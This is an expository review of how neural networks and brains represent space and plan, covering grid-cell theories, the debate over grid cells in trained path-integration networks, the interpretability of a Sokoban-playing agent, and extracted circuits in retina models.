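Twelve neurons could represent thousands of positions if any combination of them could be active, since they have 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns. But if patterns were assigned to positions arbitrarily, a circuit would need a long table of which pattern follows which after a step. With modules, a step to the right always activates the next neuron in each module, returning to neuron 0 after the last one. The same rule moves from position 17 to 18 and from 59 to 60. Grid cells seem to have less capacity than they could, but a short rule can update them at every position.

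In the modular code, a small slip in one module can cause a large error in position. If the animal is at position 5 and the module with period 5 slips by one neuron, the combination indicates position 41. The modules therefore need something to keep them consistent, such as landmarks. Sreenivasan and Fiete argued in 2011 that the spare capacity can also help correct errors. In a corridor with only 20 positions, for instance, a reading of 41 shows that a module has slipped.

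### Tests in the brain

The attractor model predicts that the set of possible activity patterns across all the cells of a module has the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This is because shifting the array of bumps by one full spacing in either of two independent directions returns the module's activity to where it started. Some video games have the same layout, because a player who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. In 2022 Gardner and colleagues reported that the activity of real grid modules lies on a torus.

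This result fits the attractor model but doesn't rule out other models. Xu and colleagues argue that path integration more or less requires a torus. Steps north and east lead to the same place in either order, so the corresponding updates to the code must also give the same result in either order. Firing rates are limited, so the activity patterns must stay within a bounded range. A torus is the only shape that meets these conditions for a code that can move continuously in two dimensions.

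Constraining a network's activity to a torus doesn't guarantee hexagonal firing fields either. Xu and colleagues built a network with this constraint and trained it to preserve short distances. Hexagonal fields appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. The fields were diffuse on a small torus and closer to square on a large one. They leave open what makes the fields hexagonal in the brain.

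If connections within a module hold the grid pattern together, two cells that fire together in one room should also fire together in another, and even during sleep, when the senses provide little guidance. Schaeffer and colleagues list this among the predictions that experiments later confirmed. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* adds that grid firing persists in the dark, although distant landmarks normally set the orientation of the lattice.

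Vollan and colleagues tested the mechanism that moves the pattern by using spike timing to infer connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells. The inferred connections had the shift that the model requires. This is weaker evidence than the fly's wiring diagram, because cells can fire in a regular order without being directly connected.

Disrupting grid cells also impairs path integration. Gil and colleagues removed NMDA glutamate receptors from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas of mice. Grid firing broke down while other spatially tuned cells kept their tuning, and the mice did worse at tasks that require path integration. Lesions of the entorhinal cortex have a similar effect, but the receptor experiment is more selective because lesions destroy all the area's cell types. Losing the receptors may also have affected processes other than grid firing.

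### Grid cells in trained networks

The attractor model is a hand-designed theory. If networks trained only to track their position also developed grid cells, that would suggest grid cells exist because they are a good way to do path integration.

In these experiments, a recurrent network receives a starting position and then a velocity at each moment, and must output the current position. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained networks to output two coordinates. Some units developed grid-like firing, although the grids were often square. The same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to represent position with outputs that resembled place cells. One layer developed somewhat hexagonal patterns when trained with dropout, which randomly silenced half its units at each step. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that these patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

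Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer hexagons from 2019 onwards. Their networks also reported position through outputs that each had a preferred place. The usual target for such an output is a Gaussian, a smooth bump of activity centred on that place. They instead subtracted a wider bump from a narrower one, which put a trough around each target's peak. They also prevented the units' activity from becoming negative.

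Their theory explains why this works. Correlations between the targets act much like the connections in the attractor model, and the trough acts like inhibition, so training favours ripples of a particular spacing. A plain Gaussian has no trough to act like inhibition, so training favours a uniform pattern. If activity can't be negative, the best combination is three ripples at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

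### A sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer and colleagues asked how often grid cells appear when researchers don't make such choices. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks in a simulated arena of 2.2 by 2.2 metres, varying the architecture, the nonlinearity, the training algorithm and how the output encoded position. They passed a network if its error was below 10 centimetres, and counted it as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

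According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had any grid-like units. The 10 per cent figure depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They concentrated on settings that had produced grids before and used a lenient standard for what counted as grid-like. Both choices should have made grids look more common than they are.

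The form of the target mattered most. Networks that reported coordinates, or a distance and an angle, didn't develop grid cells. Neither did networks with Gaussian targets. A few of their units scored well because they had a triangular shape, but the pattern didn't repeat. Lattices appeared only with some of the targets that had a trough. Sorscher and colleagues' papers described subtracting bumps of equal height, but their code first rescaled each bump so that the activity across all outputs added up to one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this rescaling was essential.

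When they varied the bumps' relative heights more finely, only one of 1,086 training runs matched or beat the rescaled targets. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights scored poorly.

The grids also lacked some features of real ones. Each network developed a single module, and the width of the target determined the grid's spacing. Unlike the targets, real place cells have no trough and vary in the size and number of their fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets similar variety, the networks tracked their position just as well but no longer developed grids. They concluded that the researchers who designed the targets had built the grid into them, and that nobody would have predicted grid cells from such training without already knowing about them.

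The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result with a network is less impressive than using the network to make a prediction, because networks have many parameters. Fiete, one of the researchers who ran the sweep, also co-wrote one of the competing theories, the attractor model of 2009. But the team published its code, so other researchers can check the result.

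### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022, and *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes their main points. Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that the theory already explained which networks in the sweep developed grids. They also said that Gaussian targets can work with suitable settings, and that grids still appear when the width of the targets changes.

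In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues say their main complaint was about the prominent claims, not fine-tuning. They argue that those claims credited path integration for the grid-like units, when the theory is about the targets. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves obtained grid-like units from the same targets in a simple network that received no velocity signal and so wasn't integrating a path.

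Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the new code for Gaussian targets. It produced square lattices in a layer with 50 per cent dropout. The lattices disappeared when the researchers reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm, although the network still tracked its position. When they returned to the original architecture and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres, they found no lattices distinguishable from smoothed noise.

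The disagreement about width was partly about the range tested. According to the rejoinder, the reply showed robust grids for widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, while the earlier sweep had covered 8 to 20 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their test with 4,096 units, the number used in the reply, and the grids were again sensitive to width. They also found that keeping activity from becoming negative strengthened square lattices as well as hexagonal ones, a result the theory doesn't predict.

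A theory that needs particular settings could still be right, since a brain could have those settings. A more damaging problem is that place cells don't show the trough that produces the grid in the theory.

### A high score for the wrong reason

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model predicts recordings well. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues used the activity of networks trained on targets with a trough to predict the activity of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex. The networks explained almost as much of the variance as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks have few grid units and only one module.

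They suspect that the method is too forgiving. For each mouse neuron, it searches for the weighted sum of network units that fits best. A network with more varied activity offers more ingredients for the sum, whether or not it works like the brain. They measured variety by the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10. If one direction has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, the ratio is only about 1.2. Networks with a higher ratio had predicted the mouse cells better, and two other groups found a similar relation in models of vision and hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a correlation of this kind was not yet strong evidence.

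### What path integration contributes

Path integration helps explain a different one of the four facts, that the grid cells in a module share one orientation. Several theories derive hexagonal fields from the requirement that cells encode position well, but the resulting lattices have two orientations, 30° apart. Adding path integration to these theories aligns the lattices. Xu and colleagues conclude from the literature that Dorrell and Whittington reviewed that path integration selects shifted copies of a single lattice.

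Shifted copies of the same lattice are inefficient for encoding position alone. A cell responds the same way at two positions one spacing apart, and so does every other cell in its module, because their lattices differ only by a shift. Rotating some of the lattices would help tell the positions apart, but the simple rule for updating the code would no longer work.

To produce several modules, the theory needs another assumption about how other neurons read the code. In the corridor example, three neurons are active at position 17, and each is also active at many other positions. A linear readout, which only adds up weighted activity, responds partly to every position that shares one or two of these neurons. Identifying position 17 alone requires a nonlinear step that checks that all three are active. Dorrell and colleagues looked for the best codes under different requirements. The table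 gives the results when neurons are scarce and their activity can't be negative.

| How the code is judged | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with single fields | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with many irregular fields | Several grid modules |

If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Schaeffer and colleagues have also trained networks to do path integration while keeping the codes for different positions well separated. These networks develop several modules without being given any place-like targets.

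So theorists can now derive three of the four facts from path integration, an accurate nonlinear code and limits on neural activity, but no such model has yet produced the conjunctive cells as well. The models that yield several modules use a different set of connection weights for each movement, so the conjunctive cells have no role in them.

Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks could still integrate their path without their grid units. The networks relied mostly on units that fire in parallel bands. Chu and colleagues explain that the networks split the plane into two directions and track position along each with a ring attractor like the fly's. The networks then combine the bands into grids because the training rewards grid-like patterns. In the attractor model, by contrast, the grid cells themselves track position.

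Real grids are also less regular than these theories suggest. They bend along the walls of trapezoidal rooms and shift towards rewards. In three dimensions, the firing fields of grid cells do not seem to form a regular lattice at all. Landmarks that recentre an otherwise perfect grid might explain some of the distortions in flat rooms, but researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the three-dimensional results.

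### Spatial cells without navigation

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love suggest that cells with recognisable spatial tuning may appear in any sufficiently complex system, whether or not the system uses them to navigate.

In one study, researchers took networks designed to recognise objects in photographs and showed them views of a virtual room from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. None of the networks had learned to navigate. Linear probes could still decode position, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the networks' activity, even at positions not used to fit the probes. This also worked for networks with random weights. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, which respond near walls.

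Luo, Mok and Love then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and refitted the probes. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the same number of units at random. They conclude that the search for cell types is misguided and that researchers should study whole populations of neurons.

The study did not report grid cells, as one of its peer reviewers pointed out, so it offers little direct evidence about the best-known case of spatial tuning. The reviewers also objected that the networks got all their spatial information from visual input, and that the room's walls had distinctive features. Such a network could not keep track of its position in the dark, where many spatial cells in rodents continue to work. The preferred directions of real head-direction cells also rotate together when landmarks move, while the networks' units might just be responding to particular views.

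Another reviewer found the removal experiment too weak for the conclusion, because reading a position from a large population of units is not navigation. A proper test would remove units from a network while it was navigating. The experiment also refits the probe after each removal, so the removed units could still matter to a system that already relied on them. Luo, Mok and Love reply that they are offering a null hypothesis for claims about special cells, not a model of the brain. Their work is useful as a null hypothesis because it shows that spatial tuning alone is weak evidence that a cell contributes to navigation.

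The better evidence about grid cells comes from relations between cells. Their firing patterns keep the same relative positions from room to room and in sleep, and conjunctive cells appear to connect to them with the required shift. Neither finding follows from the shape of one cell's firing map, and there is no comparable evidence for the image networks.

An explanation based on cell types therefore needs to include how each type affects the others. Someone who found the grid units in the trained networks and stopped there would have missed the band units that track position. Experimenters could test the attractor model directly by silencing only the conjunctive cells that prefer east. If the model is right, this should leave the westward push unopposed, so that the represented position drifts west while the animal stands still.

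## How a trained network plans routes in a box-pushing game

An animal or robot that knows its position still has to work out how to get somewhere else. To study how a network finds routes, researchers trained one to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled board. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned the game by trial and error, without being programmed to plan.

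*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what a network learned from training on a box-pushing game. The network holds grids of numbers that line up with the board and mark which way a box should go from each square. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and erases routes that run into walls. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. This explanation is short and uses few kinds of parts, although the network has many parameters.

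### The game and the agent

A Sokoban player moves up, down, left or right and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method for solving it that stays fast as the boards grow.

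In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on boards of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Training lasted two billion steps.

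The network receives the board as an image with one pixel per square. It has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The filters between channels cover 3 by 3 squares, so a route can grow by one square per layer. A final block of ordinary units turns the last layer's channels into a choice among the four moves.

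This design has no part that simulates future moves or searches through them, but the agent that Guez and colleagues trained solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent after the same number of training steps.

### Evidence that it plans

An agent might solve such levels using a large stock of learned reactions, without planning, so Guez and colleagues tested whether extra time to compute helped. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the unchanged board. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without convolutional layers did not improve with the extra steps.

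In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the same kind of agent and found that six extra steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a plain-language account of this work, describes a level that the agent solves with extra time but makes unsolvable without it.

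The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses points for every move. Giving the network six extra steps of computation removed about three quarters of these early circles. Walking in circles therefore seems to give the network more time to compute before it makes a push that it can't undo.

Linear probes gave more direct evidence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activity at a single square. One predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, they saw connected routes growing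 forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans by editing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found. They used hand-made levels with a short and a long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Edits of similar size in random directions did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. The network therefore uses the information that the probes read.

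In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported that a probe could predict over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They found no separate scores for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the best. The probes showed that the network has a plan and improves it over time, but not how the network constructs it.

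### Routes stored in channels

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network and found they could read its plan without probes. In 20 channels, a strong value at a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. For example, a "down" channel has strong values at every square from which the agent will push a box down. Another 10 channels represent the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine two or more directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels.

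Each direction has several channels, partly because some channels hold pushes planned for up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones. This separation matters when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The second box's push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

The network also has to turn routes for boxes into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so a filter shifts the "down" route for boxes up one square and copies it into a "down" channel for the agent. Other channels pick out the agent's next step from its route and spread it across the whole board for the final block to read.

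### How a route grows

The first filters respond to the picture of the board. At squares near a box, they activate path channels that point away from the box, and at squares near a target, they activate ones that point towards the target. This gives every possible route a short piece at each end.

Other filters extend the pieces. Suppose R, L, U and D are the values of the channels for right, left, up and down at column x and row y, with rows counted from the top. In an idealised form, the extension filters send the "right" channel at that square the input

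a[R(x−1, y) + R(x+1, y)] + b[D(x, y−1) + U(x, y+1) + D(x+1, y) + U(x+1, y)].

The first term, R(x−1, y), extends routes forward, because a box pushed right from the square on the left arrives at this one and can continue right. R(x+1, y) extends them backward, because if the route goes right from the square on the right, the box may have got there by a push to the right from this one. The terms in the second bracket handle turns in the same two ways. The weight a is larger than b, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. The equations for the other directions are the same after a rotation.

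Walls stop a route by adding negative values to the path channels. The extension filters carry both positive and negative values along a route, so a negative value at a dead end travels back and erases the route that led there. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing backwards from the target went straight past a junction, turned, and hit a wall. The negative value then weakened the route as far back as the junction, where the other branch grew and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

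The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so a small advantage for one direction soon becomes a large one. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within a couple of steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

### A small level by hand

A made-up level shows these steps together. Walls surround the board on all sides.

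| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | agent | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | floor |
| **4** | floor | floor | wall | target |

The box can go right along row 2 and then down column d to the target. It can also go down column b, but it can't get from there to the target because walls block column c. The next table shows these two routes and leaves out pushes to the left and up. Real values change more gradually than the ones in the table.

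| Stage | Route through d2 | Route through b4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Right" at b2, next to "down" at d3 above the target | "Down" at b2 |
| 1 | "Right" reaches c2 and "down" reaches d2, so the two ends join | "Down" reaches b3 |
| 2 | Stays active | The route reaches b4, with walls below and to the right |
| 3 | Stays active | Negative values from the walls erase it at b4, then at b3 |
| 4 | "Right" wins at b2 | "Down" fades at b2 |

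Competition also selects "down" at d2, which leads to the target, over "right", which would lead into the outer wall. The agent can now push the box right twice, walk through c1 to d1, and push it down twice.

The joined route took only one extension because it grew from both ends. The agent usually takes short routes because they have fewer squares to fill in, so they tend to join first and suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when each was missing two squares, but chose the shorter one when the longer was missing three and the shorter was still missing two.

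They regard the values in the path channels as a rough estimate of how good each push is, and the agent as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself looks for ways to reach a goal. The estimate ignores a route's length, whereas the reward used in training penalises every step. Parts of rival routes compete, but nobody has found a place where the network scores complete plans, so whether this counts as search depends on the definition.

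### How well the explanation holds up

Taufeeque and colleagues first checked that the path channels hold the plan. They cleared what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the board. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

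The researchers also edited the network's channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent change its next move.

| Channels edited | Number of channels | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Box and agent routes together | 30 | 88.1% |
| Box routes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent routes | 10 | 53.2% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the network's output. The score for box routes is better evidence about planning. It is slightly higher than the 2024 probe's 82.5 per cent for box moves. The channels for the agent's routes score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

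A broader test of the erasing mechanism gave mixed results. The researchers found cases where part of a route suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive saved the route in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels also take part in the competition between directions and help to avoid dead positions.

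The explanation also suggested how to make the agent work on larger boards. Its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, presumably because it trained only on small boards. Strengthening the filters that update the channels let it solve a 40-by-40-square level that it had failed before. The paper's main text reports a 1.4-fold increase in the extension filters, but its appendix reports a 1.2-fold increase in all the filters that update the channels and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The appendix also reports that strengthening only the path channels' filters worked less well. The result fits the idea that routes fade, but it doesn't show that the extension filters alone were too weak.

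Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension filters. Most also had the expected competition between directions. The researchers compared the networks using an automatic labelling method, which had recovered the first network's box and agent channels only moderately well. These results make it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run, though all five networks had the same architecture.

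### What is still missing

Taufeeque and colleagues say they "partially reverse-engineer" the network. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Many of the real filters also differ from the idealised pattern, often by being shifted or having an extra square or two. The analysis largely ignores a second memory inside each layer, yet fixing that memory at its average value at the start of every step lowered performance by about 21 per cent.

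The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The explanation doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also make the agent choose a different route for no apparent reason.

A demanding test would be to write the rules as a program, without trained weights, and see whether the program plays as well as the network. Taufeeque and colleagues did not do this. *Looped Actor* (2026) uses the same kind of Sokoban levels but compares trained agents to find out what repeated computation contributes.

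The network's final block contains about 0.8 million parameters, well over half of the total. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a 135-parameter readout that picks the same move about 78 per cent of the time on medium levels. With this readout, the network could run on larger boards, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that exceeded 10 squares in both directions. So choosing a move from a finished plan needs few parameters, though the readout still makes many choices that differ from the original block's. Nobody has shown that constructing the plan also needs few parameters.

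### A maze and a blind agent

Explanations of what other navigation networks represent are shorter, but accounts of how they use those representations are less detailed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

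Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese, the agent's goal. Changing one of that layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. They also replaced the values of all 11 channels with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at a junction in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same position. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. The researchers did not explain how the network finds a route to the cheese.

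In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses without sight or touch. A sensor gave each agent its position and heading, so it didn't have to do path integration. In new houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, often by following walls. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory up to about a thousand steps.

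The memory also contained something like a map. Wijmans and colleagues copied the memory of an agent that had finished a trip into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts, skipping detours that the first had made. A decoder could also draw the free floor space from the memory. However, the memory isn't laid out like the house, so researchers can't place it over a floor plan and read it as they can with the Sokoban channels. They know that it contains a map, but not which rules update the map or turn it into a route.

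### Does a simple world explain the short explanation?

Even if skills learned from a complicated world are hard to explain briefly, skill at Sokoban should be easier to explain. A push has the same effect everywhere on the board, so a few small filters can describe it, whereas no such rule determines where the walls of a house are.

The network's design also makes it easier to explain briefly. Its channels have the same layout as the board, and its filters apply the same weights at every square. Guez and colleagues trained another recurrent network on Sokoban that used a plain list of numbers as its memory instead of a grid, and it still solved 74 per cent of the easy levels. Explaining that network would help separate the effect of the design from the effect of the simple game world. If researchers could explain it only with a long list of weights, the first network's architecture would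 be a large part of the reason its explanation is short.

The game is hard to play despite its simple rules. The network solves 99.3 per cent of easy levels, but only 76.6 per cent of medium and 42.8 per cent of hard ones when it gets no extra time. The known mechanism best explains how the network plans a route for a single box. In a crowded level, the player must also decide which box to move first and which squares to keep clear for the others. These decisions depend on the whole board, and it is still unclear whether the network uses a short rule or many separate heuristics to make them.

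## How the retina signals a break in a pattern

The retina is the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. Photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose spikes travel to the brain. Amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, adjust the signals on the way. ON cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells respond when it gets darker.

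Researchers can't record every cell of a working retina, so some have trained artificial networks to predict what ganglion cells do and then looked for short explanations inside those networks. One of these explanations concerns a burst that some ganglion cells fire when a regular series of light flashes stops. The burst is timed to the first missing flash. A circuit with three pathways can reproduce it, but experiments in mice suggest that the circuit leaves out something the timing depends on.

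### Why one filter is not enough

An LN model, with its single filter, can predict a ganglion cell's response well when the whole screen flickers at a fixed contrast, but it does badly with fine patterns. Suppose a cell receives input from two neighbouring patches of a striped image, and the stripes swap places. One patch gets brighter and the other gets darker, each by 1 unit. A filter that weights the patches equally adds 1 and −1, so the model predicts no response, but real ganglion cells can fire at every swap. A model can reproduce this if it sets negative values to zero before adding, which makes the total 1 at each swap.

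Such a model has two layers. *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) fitted one to ganglion cells' responses to white noise, a randomly flickering checkerboard. The model predicted spikes 53 per cent better than an LN model, and its first-layer units resembled bipolar cells. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues, 2024) found that ganglion cells in two mammals, marmosets and mice, also combine their inputs nonlinearly.

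Models of the retina's response to natural scenes seem to need a third layer. Signals in the retina pass through up to three strong thresholds, at the outputs of the bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) found that convolutional networks predicted the responses of salamander ganglion cells better with each added layer up to three, but adding more layers didn't improve the predictions.

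Their network had about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 4,000 for an LN model. Even so, with 25 minutes of recordings it predicted new responses better than an LN model did with 60 minutes, perhaps because sharing filters across positions limits what the network can learn. After training only on white noise, it also predicted responses to natural scenes better.

### A network fitted to the salamander retina

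Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of these networks in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They showed salamander retinas photographs that changed every second and jittered to mimic small eye movements. They trained a separate network for each of three retinas on about 54 minutes of recordings. They analyzed 26 ganglion cells, 25 of them mainly OFF cells.

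Each network receives the last 400 milliseconds of a film of 50 by 50 squares. Its first layer has eight kinds of unit, each with its own filter in space and time, repeated at 36 by 36 positions. The second layer has eight more kinds, repeated at 26 by 26 positions. The third layer gives each ganglion cell a separate weight for every second-layer unit, or 5,408 weights per cell. The network for the retina with 17 cells has about 100,000 parameters in total.

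To test the networks, the researchers showed a new minute of film five to ten times and averaged each cell's responses. The networks' predictions correlated with these averages almost as well as averages from different showings correlated with each other. They also correlated much better than an LN model's predictions did. More showings would give steadier averages that correlate better with each other, so the networks may be further from perfect than they look.

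The researchers also asked whether units inside the networks resembled real interneurons, the cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. They used recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas, none of which they had used to fit the networks. For each recorded cell, they found which of a network's 16 kinds of unit responded most similarly to white noise. The best match between a recorded cell and a unit was about as close as the best match between two recorded cells. Choosing the best match tends to raise the similarity score, but it does so in both comparisons.

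This is evidence that the networks do some of the same intermediate steps as the retina. It doesn't show that they are wired the same way, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell. In the networks, a unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which retinal cells rarely do. The first layer is also built as if bipolar cells add up their inputs linearly before their outputs pass a threshold. Schreyer and Gollisch (2021) noted that there was little data on whether this is true across the many types of bipolar cell.

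### From 10,368 units to three

In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) worried that such models merely replace one complex system people don't understand with another. They wanted to extract a small circuit from the network for each response that interested them.

They began by working out how much each first-layer unit contributes to a ganglion cell's firing rate. Their method, called integrated gradients, fades the stimulus in from a plain grey screen to full contrast. At each stage it measures how much a small change in the unit's activity would change the firing rate. The contribution of unit i is

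Aᵢ = zᵢ × (average of ∂r/∂zᵢ from grey to full contrast).

Here r is the firing rate and zᵢ is the unit's activity at full contrast, before the threshold is applied. The average in brackets is the unit's effective weight. If a grey screen produces no firing, the contributions of all the units add up exactly to r.

For example, suppose a cell fires at the rate 2a − b − 1, or not at all when that is negative. At full contrast the inputs are a = 3 and b = 2, so the rate is 3. As the stimulus fades in, the cell stays silent until a quarter of full contrast. Its average sensitivity to a is therefore three quarters of 2, or 1.5, and its average sensitivity to b is three quarters of −1, or −0.75. The contributions are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and 2 × −0.75 = −1.5, which add up to 3. Sensitivities measured only at the grey screen would have been zero for both inputs.

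The first layer has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units, so Tanaka and colleagues group them. When the whole screen flashes, all copies of one kind of unit have the same activity, so the researchers add their contributions together, which leaves eight numbers. A moving bar looks the same all along its length, so they add up only the copies along the bar, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288 numbers.

Finally, they keep the types of unit that contribute most and connect them directly to the ganglion cell using the effective weights. The diagram no longer shows the second layer, but the weights still include its effect, and they can change from one stimulus to another and from moment to moment.

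### The missing flash

*Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina* (Schwartz, Harris and colleagues, 2007) describes how retinal ganglion cells in salamanders and mice respond to a missing flash. During a regular series of flashes, a ganglion cell may respond weakly to each flash or not at all. When the series stops, the cell fires a large burst.

The timing of the burst is harder to explain than the burst itself. At 10 flashes a second, the flashes are 100 milliseconds apart. At 8 a second, they are 125 milliseconds apart, and the time from the last flash to the burst is also about 25 milliseconds longer. The burst therefore comes at about the same delay after the next flash was due. A plot of the time from the last flash to the burst against the interval between flashes has a slope of about 1, whereas a cell that only signalled the end of the flashing would give a slope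 of 0.

Earlier models did not explain this slope well. Schwartz and Berry (2008), in *Sophisticated Temporal Pattern Recognition in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, suggested that something in the retina resonates at the rhythm of the flashes. Gao and colleagues developed this into a model in which bipolar cells oscillate, but recordings from those cells did not show these oscillations. Werner and colleagues combined an ON pathway with an OFF pathway. Their model produced a burst whose start shifted with the flash interval, but whose peak did not.

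The circuit that Tanaka and colleagues extracted has one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. The OFF pathway produces the small responses to the individual flashes, and the ON pathways together produce the burst. One ON pathway acts early, and its activity builds up over several recent flashes. The other acts later and responds only to the last flash.

A made-up example shows how memory of earlier flashes can change when the burst peaks. Suppose the early pathway's response to each flash halves every 100 milliseconds. After a long series of flashes 100 milliseconds apart, its responses add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the flashes are 200 milliseconds apart, they add up to only 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.33. The late pathway contributes the same amount in both cases. The burst therefore peaks earlier after fast flashes, when the early pathway is relatively strong, than after slow flashes, when the late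 pathway dominates.

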